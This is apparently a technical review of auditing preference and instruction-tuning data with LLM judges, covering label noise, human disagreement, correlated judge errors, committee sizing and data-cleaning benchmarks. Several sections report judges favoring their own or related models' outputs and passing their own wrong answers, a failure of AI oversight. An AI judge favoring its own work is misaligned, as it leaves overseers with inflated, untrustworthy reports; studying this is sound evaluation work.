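"The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "The Berlin Wall fell in 1991" are almost the same text, so their embeddings will be close together, but only the first is true. The assumption that examples with nearby embeddings are equally good fails for factual errors like this, which barely change the text.

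Suppose 20% of the examples are faulty and the grader is perfect, but only half of the groups of three are all right or all faulty. In the other half, each example is right or faulty independently of the others. The grader then flags a given example 20% of the time, both examples in a given pair 12% of the time, and all three 10.4% of the time. Solving the equations gives a sensitivity of 91%, a false-flag rate of 9% and a prevalence of 14%. The method counts real differences between the examples as grader errors and underestimates how many examples are faulty.

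The assumption of independent mistakes can fail too. Suppose the imperfect grader from the table always makes the same mistake on similar texts, so it flags either all three examples in a group or none. All three flag rates are then 24%. Solving the equations then gives a perfect grader and a prevalence of 24%, although the grader misses a fifth of the faults and the true prevalence is 20%. DS2 can detect a grader's mistakes only when they are inconsistent across similar texts.

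Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a single word can change whether an answer is correct. They argue that their ratings cover more than correctness, that averaging over the whole dataset reduces the effect of a few bad groups, and that the underlying method worked on images even when 20% of the examples broke the assumption. They had no true scores for a direct test.

Their indirect test compares each example's rating with those of its two neighbors. For 81% of examples, GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed by no more than one point on average. The figure was 70% for Mistral and 58% for Llama, and it rose to around 80% for all three after DS2 corrected the ratings. But DS2 corrects ratings by moving them toward those of their neighbors, so this increase is weak evidence that the new ratings are more accurate.

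The comparison does show some clear inconsistency in GPT-4o-mini's ratings. In three examples, the instruction was to give three applications of artificial intelligence and the answers were nearly identical, but the model rated them 4, 3 and 1. No definition of quality could justify such a large difference.

### What the corrected scores measure

The rating prompt covered rarity, complexity and informativeness, but not accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the question was which part of Donald Trump's body a gunshot injured in 2024. The answer said that Trump had not been shot, and GPT-4 gave it the top score of 5. A person gave it a 1 because the bullet had hit Trump's ear. (The example seems to be an illustration rather than an item from the five datasets, which date from 2023.) A model without web search can't check an event that happened after its training data ended.

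Some of DS2's corrections also lowered the scores of right answers, although these may be dull training examples. One example asked for the language of a French passage. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer, "French", 5, and DS2 changed the score to 1. The scores of a correct translation and a correctly punctuated sentence also fell from 5 to 1. Another correction helped by lowering the score from 5 to 1 for an answer that had changed a singer's name from Alan to Andrew.

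Two years later, *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same correction to 300,932 examples. At least 41% scored between 0 and 2. The paper describes the corrected scores as estimates for dividing up the data, not verified quality labels, and auditors should treat them the same way.

GPT-4o-mini rewrote the low-scoring examples into about 55,000 new ones, with several rounds of automatic checks and repairs. People then read 30 of these and found that 28 had a clear question, but only 18 had an answer that was faithful to its sources and consistent. Only 14 (47%) passed on all five criteria. This estimate is rough, with an interval of about 30 to 64%, but the dataset clearly still had many faults after several model checks.

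Having several raters label each example avoids the need to compare similar texts. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate table of error rates for each annotator. It starts with a guess at the true preferences, uses that guess to estimate how reliable each annotator is, updates the preferences accordingly, and repeats until the results settle.

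This can overturn a majority. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time prefer response A, and one who is right 95% of the time prefers response B. If both responses were equally likely to be better at the start, the probability that B is better is

(0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05) = 89%

An auditor could use the same calculation with reward models or LLM judges as the annotators. The result would still be wrong if they made the same mistakes, because the calculation treats agreement as reliability. Huang and colleagues also assume that every pair has a "true" preference, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than a claim that one answer is objectively correct.

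### The same people, asked twice

People's labels also depend on how an auditor asks the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 HH pairs in two ways. In one task, they rated each response alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and marked one as a little better or much better, or chose neither. The same two students labelled each pair in both tasks, at different times.

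| Comparison | Same preference | Opposite preferences | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, each choosing between the responses | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Two students, preferences worked out from their ratings | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| One student's choice against that student's own ratings | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

In the remaining cases, one label expressed a preference and the other didn't. The students contradicted themselves almost as often as they contradicted each other. If an auditor had one careful reader relabel HH and counted every reversed preference as an error, much of the resulting "error rate" would come from ordinary disagreement of this kind.

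The two students also tended to disagree on different pairs in the two tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a pair ambiguous if the students' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous pairs in the two tasks was 0.25, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, so few pairs were ambiguous regardless of the question.

The researchers then labelled the pairs with language models of up to eight billion parameters. They mostly measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, and treated the response with the lower perplexity as the preferred one. These labels matched human judgments moderately well on which response was better, but hardly at all on how much better. Asking the models directly for ratings worked worse. For most models, those ratings had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.25 with the human labels.

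The models agreed with each other much more than people did, with kappas mostly above 0.8. Instruction-tuned models also agreed more with their own untuned versions than with people, although the tuned models had probably seen HH in training. These were small models, and perplexity is a crude measure of preference, so current judges should do better. But the pairs that models disagreed on were mostly not the ones that people disagreed on, with an overlap below 0.07. An auditor who sends human readers only the pairs that models disagree on may miss most of the pairs that people find difficult.

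### Judges across twenty datasets

HH is only one dataset, and a judge that matches people on one task may fail on another. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human labels, a collection they call JUDGE-BENCH. It has more than 70,000 items, and the models usually got the same instructions as the human annotators. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, the best model overall:

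| Task | Kappa with people | One person's kappa with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Which response follows the instructions better | 0.84 | not available |
| The same, with misleading responses | 0.58 | not available |
| Is a summary consistent with its source | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Is a chat message toxic or a jailbreak | 0.49 | not available |
| Is a medical conversation safe | 0.01 | not available |
| Is a chatbot conversation safe | −0.24 | 0.27 |

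GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on summaries about as well as a single person did. On chatbot safety, it and the other five models in the main comparison agreed with the human labels less than they would have by chance. Models often refused to answer the safety questions, and the researchers replaced each invalid answer with a random one. Random answers would push kappa toward zero, which is chance-level agreement, but they don't explain a negative value. The models may have systematically differed from people in what they labelled unsafe, and the people also agreed poorly with each other.

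GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by kappa, averaged 0.28 across all yes-or-no and category tasks. On tasks with graded scores, its rank correlation with people averaged 0.50. Letting models reason before answering did not consistently help.

Two other findings raise concerns for audits. On graded scores, all 11 models agreed less with experts than with non-experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts, like the models, may rely more on surface features. The models also agreed less with people on machine-written text than on human-written text, and most alignment data is now machine-written.

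### Newer judges

The models in JUDGE-BENCH date from 2024, but *JudgeProfile* (2026) also found frequent disagreement with a larger set of judges. It had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses. On average, two judges picked the same winner 74% of the time. They agreed 49.8% of the time on a subset of 11,524 subjective pairs and 81.1% of the time on the rest.

With 21 judges and two possible answers, the lowest possible average agreement is 47.6%, which happens when they split 11 to 10. The judges were therefore almost evenly divided on the subjective pairs.

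The judges agreed much more often when comparing individual attributes of the responses, in 88.2% of cases. Even two judges that had picked opposite winners agreed on 83.6% of these comparisons. They mostly saw the same differences between the responses but weighted them differently, much as Yeh and colleagues found people applying "different criteria". This suggests that auditors should ask judges about specific attributes before asking for an overall winner.

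Specific criteria seem to produce stable labels. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to label 2,400 responses for properties such as correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the source, then used fixed rules to turn the labels into preference pairs. When three other judges repeated the labelling, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same direction and 1.2% reversed. The choice of judge made little difference, but all the judges were models.

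People also agree more when they have specific criteria. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two annotators compared pairs of records of AI agents at work, using written rules for each kind of case. Their kappa was between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.40 for HH, where Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately gave only general instructions. The pairs were probably easier too, because the researchers had already removed any whose label a second model check contradicted. High agreement between two people doesn't by itself show that the model-made labels were right.

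Even recent LLM judges do poorly when the question is only which response people like better. Chen and colleagues found this with GPT-5.2 on Chatbot Arena votes, where visitors had no shared criteria and each voted on their own conversation.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has a useful design for comparing human and model judgments. Four LLM judges and three people compared the same 150 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written which response. Each LLM judge saw every pair in both orders. The study took a separate majority vote for each group.

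### Why two audits can report different fault rates

Suppose two auditors examine the same 100 preference pairs. The label is right in 50 and wrong in 10. In another 15 the responses are equally good, and in the remaining 25 they are equally bad.

The same labels can produce three different fault rates, all correct, depending on which answers the auditor can give and what counts as a fault. An auditor who can answer "both good" or "both bad" and counts only wrong labels as faults reports a rate of 10%. An auditor who must pick a winner in every pair has to guess on the 40 equal pairs and contradicts about half of their labels, which raises the rate to 30%. If the first auditor also counts "both bad" pairs as faults, the rate is 35%.

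The published figures for HH differ for similar reasons:

- Eight reward models unanimously reject 7% of the labels, and a majority of them rejects 26%.
- The ten reward models that Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained on HH itself gave a negative average gap to about 25% of the pairs. That is close to the majority vote, but the two methods don't necessarily flag the same pairs.
- Three people found the rejected response better in 25% of 160 pairs, which could mean as little as 7% of the dataset.

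Chehbouni and colleagues found that 44% of chosen responses were harmful, but this figure also measures something different, because they read only the chosen response in each pair, and only in the harmless part of the dataset.

Estimates for other datasets vary even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists the estimated share of wrong labels in public preference datasets. The estimate is 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labeled by both people and models, and nearly 50% for the worst dataset. A low figure can mean that the labels are good or that the checker shares the labelers' preferences.

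Fault rates from different audits can be compared only if each auditor reports what counted as a fault, which answers the graders could give, how the sample was drawn and weighted, and what cut-off or voting rule turned scores into verdicts.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Studies usually measure how well judges agree with people or with other judges. *AURA* (2026), for example, estimates whether a judge's preference matches a person's, to decide whether to trust the judge, correct it or ask a person to check. Measuring agreement is useful for predicting human preferences, but less useful for finding false statements, because a judge that matches people will also match their mistakes.

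One pair of graders can agree more often than another and still be less accurate, if both graders in the pair make the same mistakes. Two graders that are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they were each right only 70% of the time but made identical mistakes, they would agree on every question.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. Graders can agree and still be wrong, but when two of them give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, at least one must be wrong. If every pair in *JudgeProfile* had a right answer, judges that agree 74% of the time would be right at most 87% of the time on average. On the subjective pairs, the limit would be 75%.

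Bavaresco and colleagues make the same point about their own benchmark, where people and models may agree because they have similar biases. They recommend testing judges against human labels for the specific task, and say the reliability of those labels may need checking too.

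## When models grade data that models wrote

Llama-3.1-405B wrote the largest new part of SmolTalk, smaller Llama models helped to filter it, and Djuhera and colleagues later audited it with Llama-3.3-70B. If Llama models share a false belief or a taste for a certain style, the same faults can pass all three steps. This is an example of circularity, which takes three forms:

- Self-grading: a model rates its own responses.
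- Grading a relative: the judge and the writer belong to the same family, or one of them trained on the other's output.
- Shared errors: the judge and the writer have no known connection but make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar data.

An auditor can avoid having a model grade its own output by using a different model as the judge. It is harder to avoid a judge related to the model that wrote the data, because developers often keep their training data secret. Even models from rival companies can share errors, and an auditor can only find out by comparing the models' mistakes.

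### Two graders who miss the same faults

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 faulty examples and each of two graders misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, the second grader catches 80% of the 200 examples that the first one missed, leaving 40 (4%) undetected. If they always miss the same examples, the second grader catches none of those 200, so 20% remain undetected.

The independent graders agree on 68% of the faulty examples (0.8² + 0.2²), and the other two agree on all of them. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy until somebody has measured how much the graders' mistakes overlap.

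For partial overlap, let ρ be the correlation between the two graders' misses. The share of faults that escape both is then

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

This is 7.2% when ρ is 0.2 and 12% when it is 0.5. Correlations between real judges' mistakes are often in this range.

### Judges and their own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports early experiments on whether models recognize their own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, and each was then shown its own summary beside one by another model or a person. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

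When asked which summary was better, the models tended to choose their own. Quality can't fully explain this, because when two models compared the same pair of summaries, one written by each, both often preferred their own.

Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples, which raised the models' accuracy at recognizing their own summaries above 90%. Their preference for those summaries rose along with it. In another test, the researchers told the judges who had written each summary but swapped the names. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labeled with their own name. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference but did not claim to have proved it. Because there is no single right way to summarize an article, the study couldn't establish how much of the preference was deserved.

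*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, exam questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When exactly one of the two answers to a mathematics problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its answer was right 97% of the time.

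But when its own answer was wrong and the other one right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on exam questions. The two results are compatible because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 960 of 1,000 comparisons, and it chooses that answer in 950 of those and in 34 of the 40 where it is wrong. Then 950 of its 984 votes for itself, or 97%, are correct. That is reassuring for someone who wants the better of two answers, but an auditor is looking for the mistakes, and the judge has overlooked 34 of its 40.

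A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to choose the replacement, it is not favoring itself.

Over 37,448 comparisons, this control explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some self-preference remained, especially in larger Qwen models. On exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62% of its vote, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. That result is based on only 50 questions.

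This is strong evidence against judges favoring text mostly because they wrote it. It is less reassuring for an auditor, since the judge passes the wrong answer either way. It suggests that disguising the author will usually help little, and that the auditor needs a judge that can solve the problems the writer got wrong.

Newer models have the same weakness. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, check responses against one criterion at a time. In the programming part, the judge predicted whether a program would pass a particular test. GPT-5 was the best judge, with 97% of its predictions correct. But it was 20 times as likely to overlook a test failure in a program it had written as in one written by an unrelated model.

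GPT-5's few failures may simply be harder to spot. To check this, the researchers divided the programs into four groups by how hard each was to judge. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the groups, but it was zero in the easiest group.

The judges did much better with simple rules such as "no commas". Their ratios were between about 1.0 and 1.5, where 1 means no self-preference, and few differed from 1 by more than chance would explain. A judge can easily spot a comma no matter who wrote the text, but a hidden bug in its own code can be harder to spot, because a model that could recognize the bug might well have avoided it.

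Pombal and colleagues also tested medical conversations, with criteria that included matters of taste such as tone. Relative to how they scored other models, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 too high, and the small Gemma 3 4B almost 11 points too high. Llama judges showed no clear self-preference. The reference was a majority vote of five models, so the study could not detect errors that most of them shared.

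### Judges and their relatives

A judge can also favor a model that learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways the model that writes training data can be related to the judge: they are the same model, one inherits from the other through training, or they belong to the same family.

The main experiment went as follows:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.
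2. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction training, so that the students had not already learned from another teacher.
3. Two students with different teachers answered the same test questions, 500 from the benchmark Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0.
4. Both teachers judged which student's answer was better.

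On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student 55.1% of the time, but Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student only 36.8% of the time. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini preferred its own student 63.2% of the time, 16.9% above the two judges' average for that student. Li and colleagues call the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%, the preference leakage score. Differences in quality between the students mostly cancel out of this score, because both judges should favor the better student.

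These are the average scores on the two benchmarks, including a later test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| The two teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

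Four of the six pairs of judges clearly favored their own students. A score near zero doesn't prove that a pair of judges is fair, because the score only measures how far the two differ. If GPT-4o and Llama shared an unjustified preference for one style, they would score zero. Three people also compared answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini favored its own students most relative to these human choices, and Llama least.

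To test the other relationships, the researchers used Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original teachers:

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The judge's student wrote the data, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The judge's student wrote the data, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
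| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The bias hardly weakened when the judge's student taught a second student, which never saw the judge's own answers. Belonging to the same model family had a smaller effect. The lowest score may be partly because the older judges were weak, since judges that choose at random would score zero on average.

The bias also depended on how the students were trained. In the same setting with GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% after fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, but 5.2% when the teacher only chose between existing responses for DPO. The bias grew with the share of the teacher's answers in mixed training data, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared. An auditor should therefore find out whether a model related to the judge wrote the responses or only labelled them.

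Preference leakage is harder to detect than open self-preference, partly because the judges don't recognize their students' writing. Li and colleagues showed judges two responses and asked which came from their own student. The judges were right only 30 to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a small BERT classifier trained on the students' responses correctly identified which of the three students had written a response 82% of the time, so the students' writing did contain recognizable traces of their teachers.

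Many of these traces are stylistic. When another model rewrote the responses to neutralize their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralizing the format had almost the same effect, and changing individual words had a somewhat smaller one. The bias was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on more open-ended tasks such as writing.

Checking model names is therefore not enough to rule out favoritism. If an open model learned from GPT-4o's answers and then wrote a dataset, a GPT judge may favor that dataset even though no GPT model wrote any of it. But a high win rate doesn't prove favoritism, because good models win often under any judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that a simple measure of family preference correlated at 0.95 with the candidates' general ability.

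### Unrelated models with the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models' mistakes are with CAPA, a variant of kappa. CAPA uses the same formula as kappa, but its expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and both be wrong on 4%, and they would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%. Expected agreement is therefore about 65%. If the models actually give the same answer on 80% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.42. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so it also accounts for the models' confidence.

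Nine judges then graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity and true accuracy separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This was partly because similar models were often more accurate, but the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

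Kim, Garg and colleagues explain how this happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). A judge that has the fall of the Berlin Wall wrongly dated to 1991 will pass a response that gives 1991 and flag one that gives 1989. It therefore overrates models that share its mistakes and underrates models that get those questions right. In their data, judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An old judge may therefore report too many faults in data from a much better model, and too few in data from a weaker model made by the same company.

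Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection. An auditor who used those two as independent judges would in effect be using one model twice.

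More accurate models were also more likely to share mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. It was stronger among instruction-tuned models than untuned ones, which suggests that alignment training may contribute, but the study did not test this directly.

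*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but this evidence is weaker because forecasters who all sensibly gave an event a 70% chance would also have identical errors once the outcome was known.

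### How many votes a committee is worth

Shared errors make a committee of judges less informative than its size suggests. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation on RewardBench 2 was 0.21, so the ten votes were worth about 3.5. On UltraFeedback they were worth 3.4. An auditor who treats the ten votes as independent will report confidence intervals that are too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

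The strongest judges appeared to share even more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91 to 93% of the RewardBench pairs, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Strong judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

Mistakes in the benchmark may explain part of this. If a reference label is wrong, good judges will all contradict it, which will look like a shared error. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the judges make independent mistakes on only 1% of pairs. Their measured accuracy will be about 94%, and the correlation between their apparent errors will be about 0.8. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label mistakes hardly changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges, but those judges were already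 wrong much more often. Label mistakes could also explain some of the rising similarity that Goel and colleagues found among more accurate models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used better reference labels, taken from the majority view of 100 people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their nine votes were worth about as much as 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, much less often than nine matching votes might suggest.

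As the committee grows, the formula's number of effective votes approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 with Kohli's correlation of 0.39. At the lower correlation of 0.21, the eight reward models that Yeh and colleagues used to check HH would count as about 3.2 effective votes. The true number may be lower, because most of them had trained on the same preference data.

### How much the remedies recover

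The simplest remedies change the judge's prompt or adjust its scores. Li and colleagues tested five of them on pairs of responses that people had also labeled. In each pair, GPT-4 compared a response from one of its students with one from another model. They measured how often GPT-4 chose its student's response when people preferred the other, then subtracted the rate of the opposite mistake, so a score of zero would mean no favoritism.

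| Remedy | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favoritism | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| A separate correction for each kind of comparison | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy made a large difference, removing about 60% of the bias. It estimates the bias on a separate set of similar comparisons, so the auditor needs such a set for each kind of material.

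Results are mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces a judge's self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it clearly reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length did best. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and found no consistent benefit, and some Qwen models favored themselves more when they reasoned first. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference when judges checked simple formatting rules. Reasoning probably helps most when it lets the judge work out the right answer, as it can in mathematics.

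A judge from another model family is a better default than self-grading. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often gained more when a different family checked their solutions than when they checked their own. As models became stronger, they became worse at checking their own solutions and better at checking those from other families. Models from different families do share errors, but a judge from another family can miss many of the same faults and still catch more than the model that wrote the data.

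A mixed committee of judges can help further. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families, which reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Including accurate judges mattered more than including many families. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, which made the committee equivalent to 3.8 independent votes instead of 1.9. Its accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% without the others.

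More complex ways of combining judges' votes have helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a method that estimates each judge's error rates. Neither recovered more than 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the right answers. The committee barely beat the best single judge on one dataset and did worse on two others. Pombal and colleagues also reduced self-preference by dropping criteria on which judges disagreed. That may make a comparison of models fairer, but in an audit the dropped criteria could be the ones needed to find faults.

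Running the code avoids the problem almost entirely for faults that the tests cover. Pombal and colleagues' judges assessed 46 to 97% of individual test results correctly, whereas running a test shows its result directly. Running code also helps because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, finding two factors of 7,387 is harder than multiplying 83 by 89 to check them. Tests can still miss bugs, especially if the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

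A reference answer should help for the same reason. A judge that would itself answer that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 can still mark "1991" wrong when the reference gives 1989. None of these experiments compared the same judge with and without a reference answer, so they do not show how much of the bias a reference would remove. If a model related to the judge wrote the reference, the reference may contain the same mistake.

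The most dependable way to estimate a fault rate is to use a random sample with independent human labels. With such a sample, prediction-powered inference stays unbiased even if the same model wrote and judged the data. The labels must be independent, but some crowdworkers secretly use language models.

Suppose a judge misses 200 of every 1,000 faults. Careful readers would find all 1,000, but a third of the "human" labels come from a model that misses the same 200. Correcting the judge's estimate with these labels will recover only about 133 of the 200 missed faults, so the estimate will still be almost 7% too low.

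## What happens when models are trained on the filtered data

Nobody knows the right label for most preference pairs, so researchers often test a cleaning method indirectly. They flag suspect examples, remove them or flip their labels, train a model on the cleaned data, and compare it with a model trained on the original data. If the model trained on the cleaned data gives better answers, they take this as evidence that the flags were useful.

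Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods this way in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They used four preference datasets: HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, which has only 8,677 training pairs. The main experiment went as follows:

1. Clean the training pairs with one of the methods.
2. Fine-tune Llama3-8B on the chosen responses.
3. Train it further on the pairs with DPO.
4. Have it answer test prompts, and average the scores that a reward model gives to the answers. This reward model took no part in the cleaning.

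Eight of the methods compare the two responses in each pair. They flag pairs in four ways, using an LLM judge (GPT-4o), reward gaps, a majority vote of six reward models, or a unanimous vote of the same six. For each way, one method removes the flagged pairs and another flips their labels. The other five methods use simpler signals, such as how many topics a prompt covers or how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response.

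These are the average rewards for the main methods:

| Cleaning method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| LLM judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| LLM judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |

Removing pairs by committee majority scored highest of the 13 methods on all four datasets. Removing the pairs that the judge flagged raised the score on three datasets and lowered it on HelpSteer2. Flipping the labels of those pairs lowered the score on all four.

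The trained model's score depends on both which pairs are flagged and what is done with them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that the committee majority rejected gave the best score of any method (8.478) and flipping them gave the worst (3.179), though an auditor would report the same fault rate in both cases.

### What the flagged pairs looked like

To understand why flipping did so badly, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee majority had flagged and 50 that it had passed. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague request, or a request for a product description with no information about the product. The responses were usually generic or made up. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping them created new mistakes. Counting the flagged pairs therefore doesn't give the number of wrong labels.

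Flipping labels may work better when it is more selective. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a training method that reverses a label only when the model is confident that it is wrong. The method treats ambiguous pairs as ties and delays acting on uncertain ones. Removing label flipping from the method caused one of the largest drops in performance.

Yeh and Li also read 100 HH pairs on which the judge and the committee disagreed, 50 flagged only by the judge and 50 flagged only by the committee. The two responses in a pair were usually of similar quality. They argue that if both responses are harmful, a judge that has to pick one will agree with the label about half the time, so about half of these pairs stay in the dataset. They say the committee's votes on such pairs tend to be mixed, which makes removal more likely.

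The first half of this explanation is plausible, but the second doesn't fit the voting rule. Removing a pair takes at least four of the six votes. If each reward model voted at random, the chance of that would be

(15 + 6 + 1) / 64 = 34%

so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than a judge that guessed. It could still remove more if most of its members leaned against the label for some shared reason. Another possibility is that the judge often gave both responses the same score, since a tie leaves the pair in the dataset.

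### How reliable the ranking is

The reward model that scored the answers was not on the committee, but reward models often share training data and biases. If the scorer and the committee both rate a certain style higher, removing pairs whose labels favor the opposite style will raise the score even if the labels were correct.

Yeh and Li rescored the answers with two other reward models. Removal by committee majority came first in six of the eight comparisons. On UltraFeedback, no cleaning came first under one of the two reward models.

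GPT-4o also compared answers from the models trained on cleaned and original data, using 200 test prompts for each comparison. By this measure, removal by committee majority was the top method only on HelpSteer2. GPT-4o had also served as a judge in the cleaning, which could have favored the judge-based methods, but there is little sign that it did. On HH and HelpSteer2, it usually preferred answers from the model trained on the original data to those from the model trained on data GPT-4o had cleaned.

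The GPT-4o results are "win-tie rates", which count a tie as a success. Two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would each have a win-tie rate of 65%, so a rate above 50% doesn't show an improvement. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had rates between 58% and 69%, although 10 of them lowered the average reward. With 200 prompts, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of about six points, so many of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

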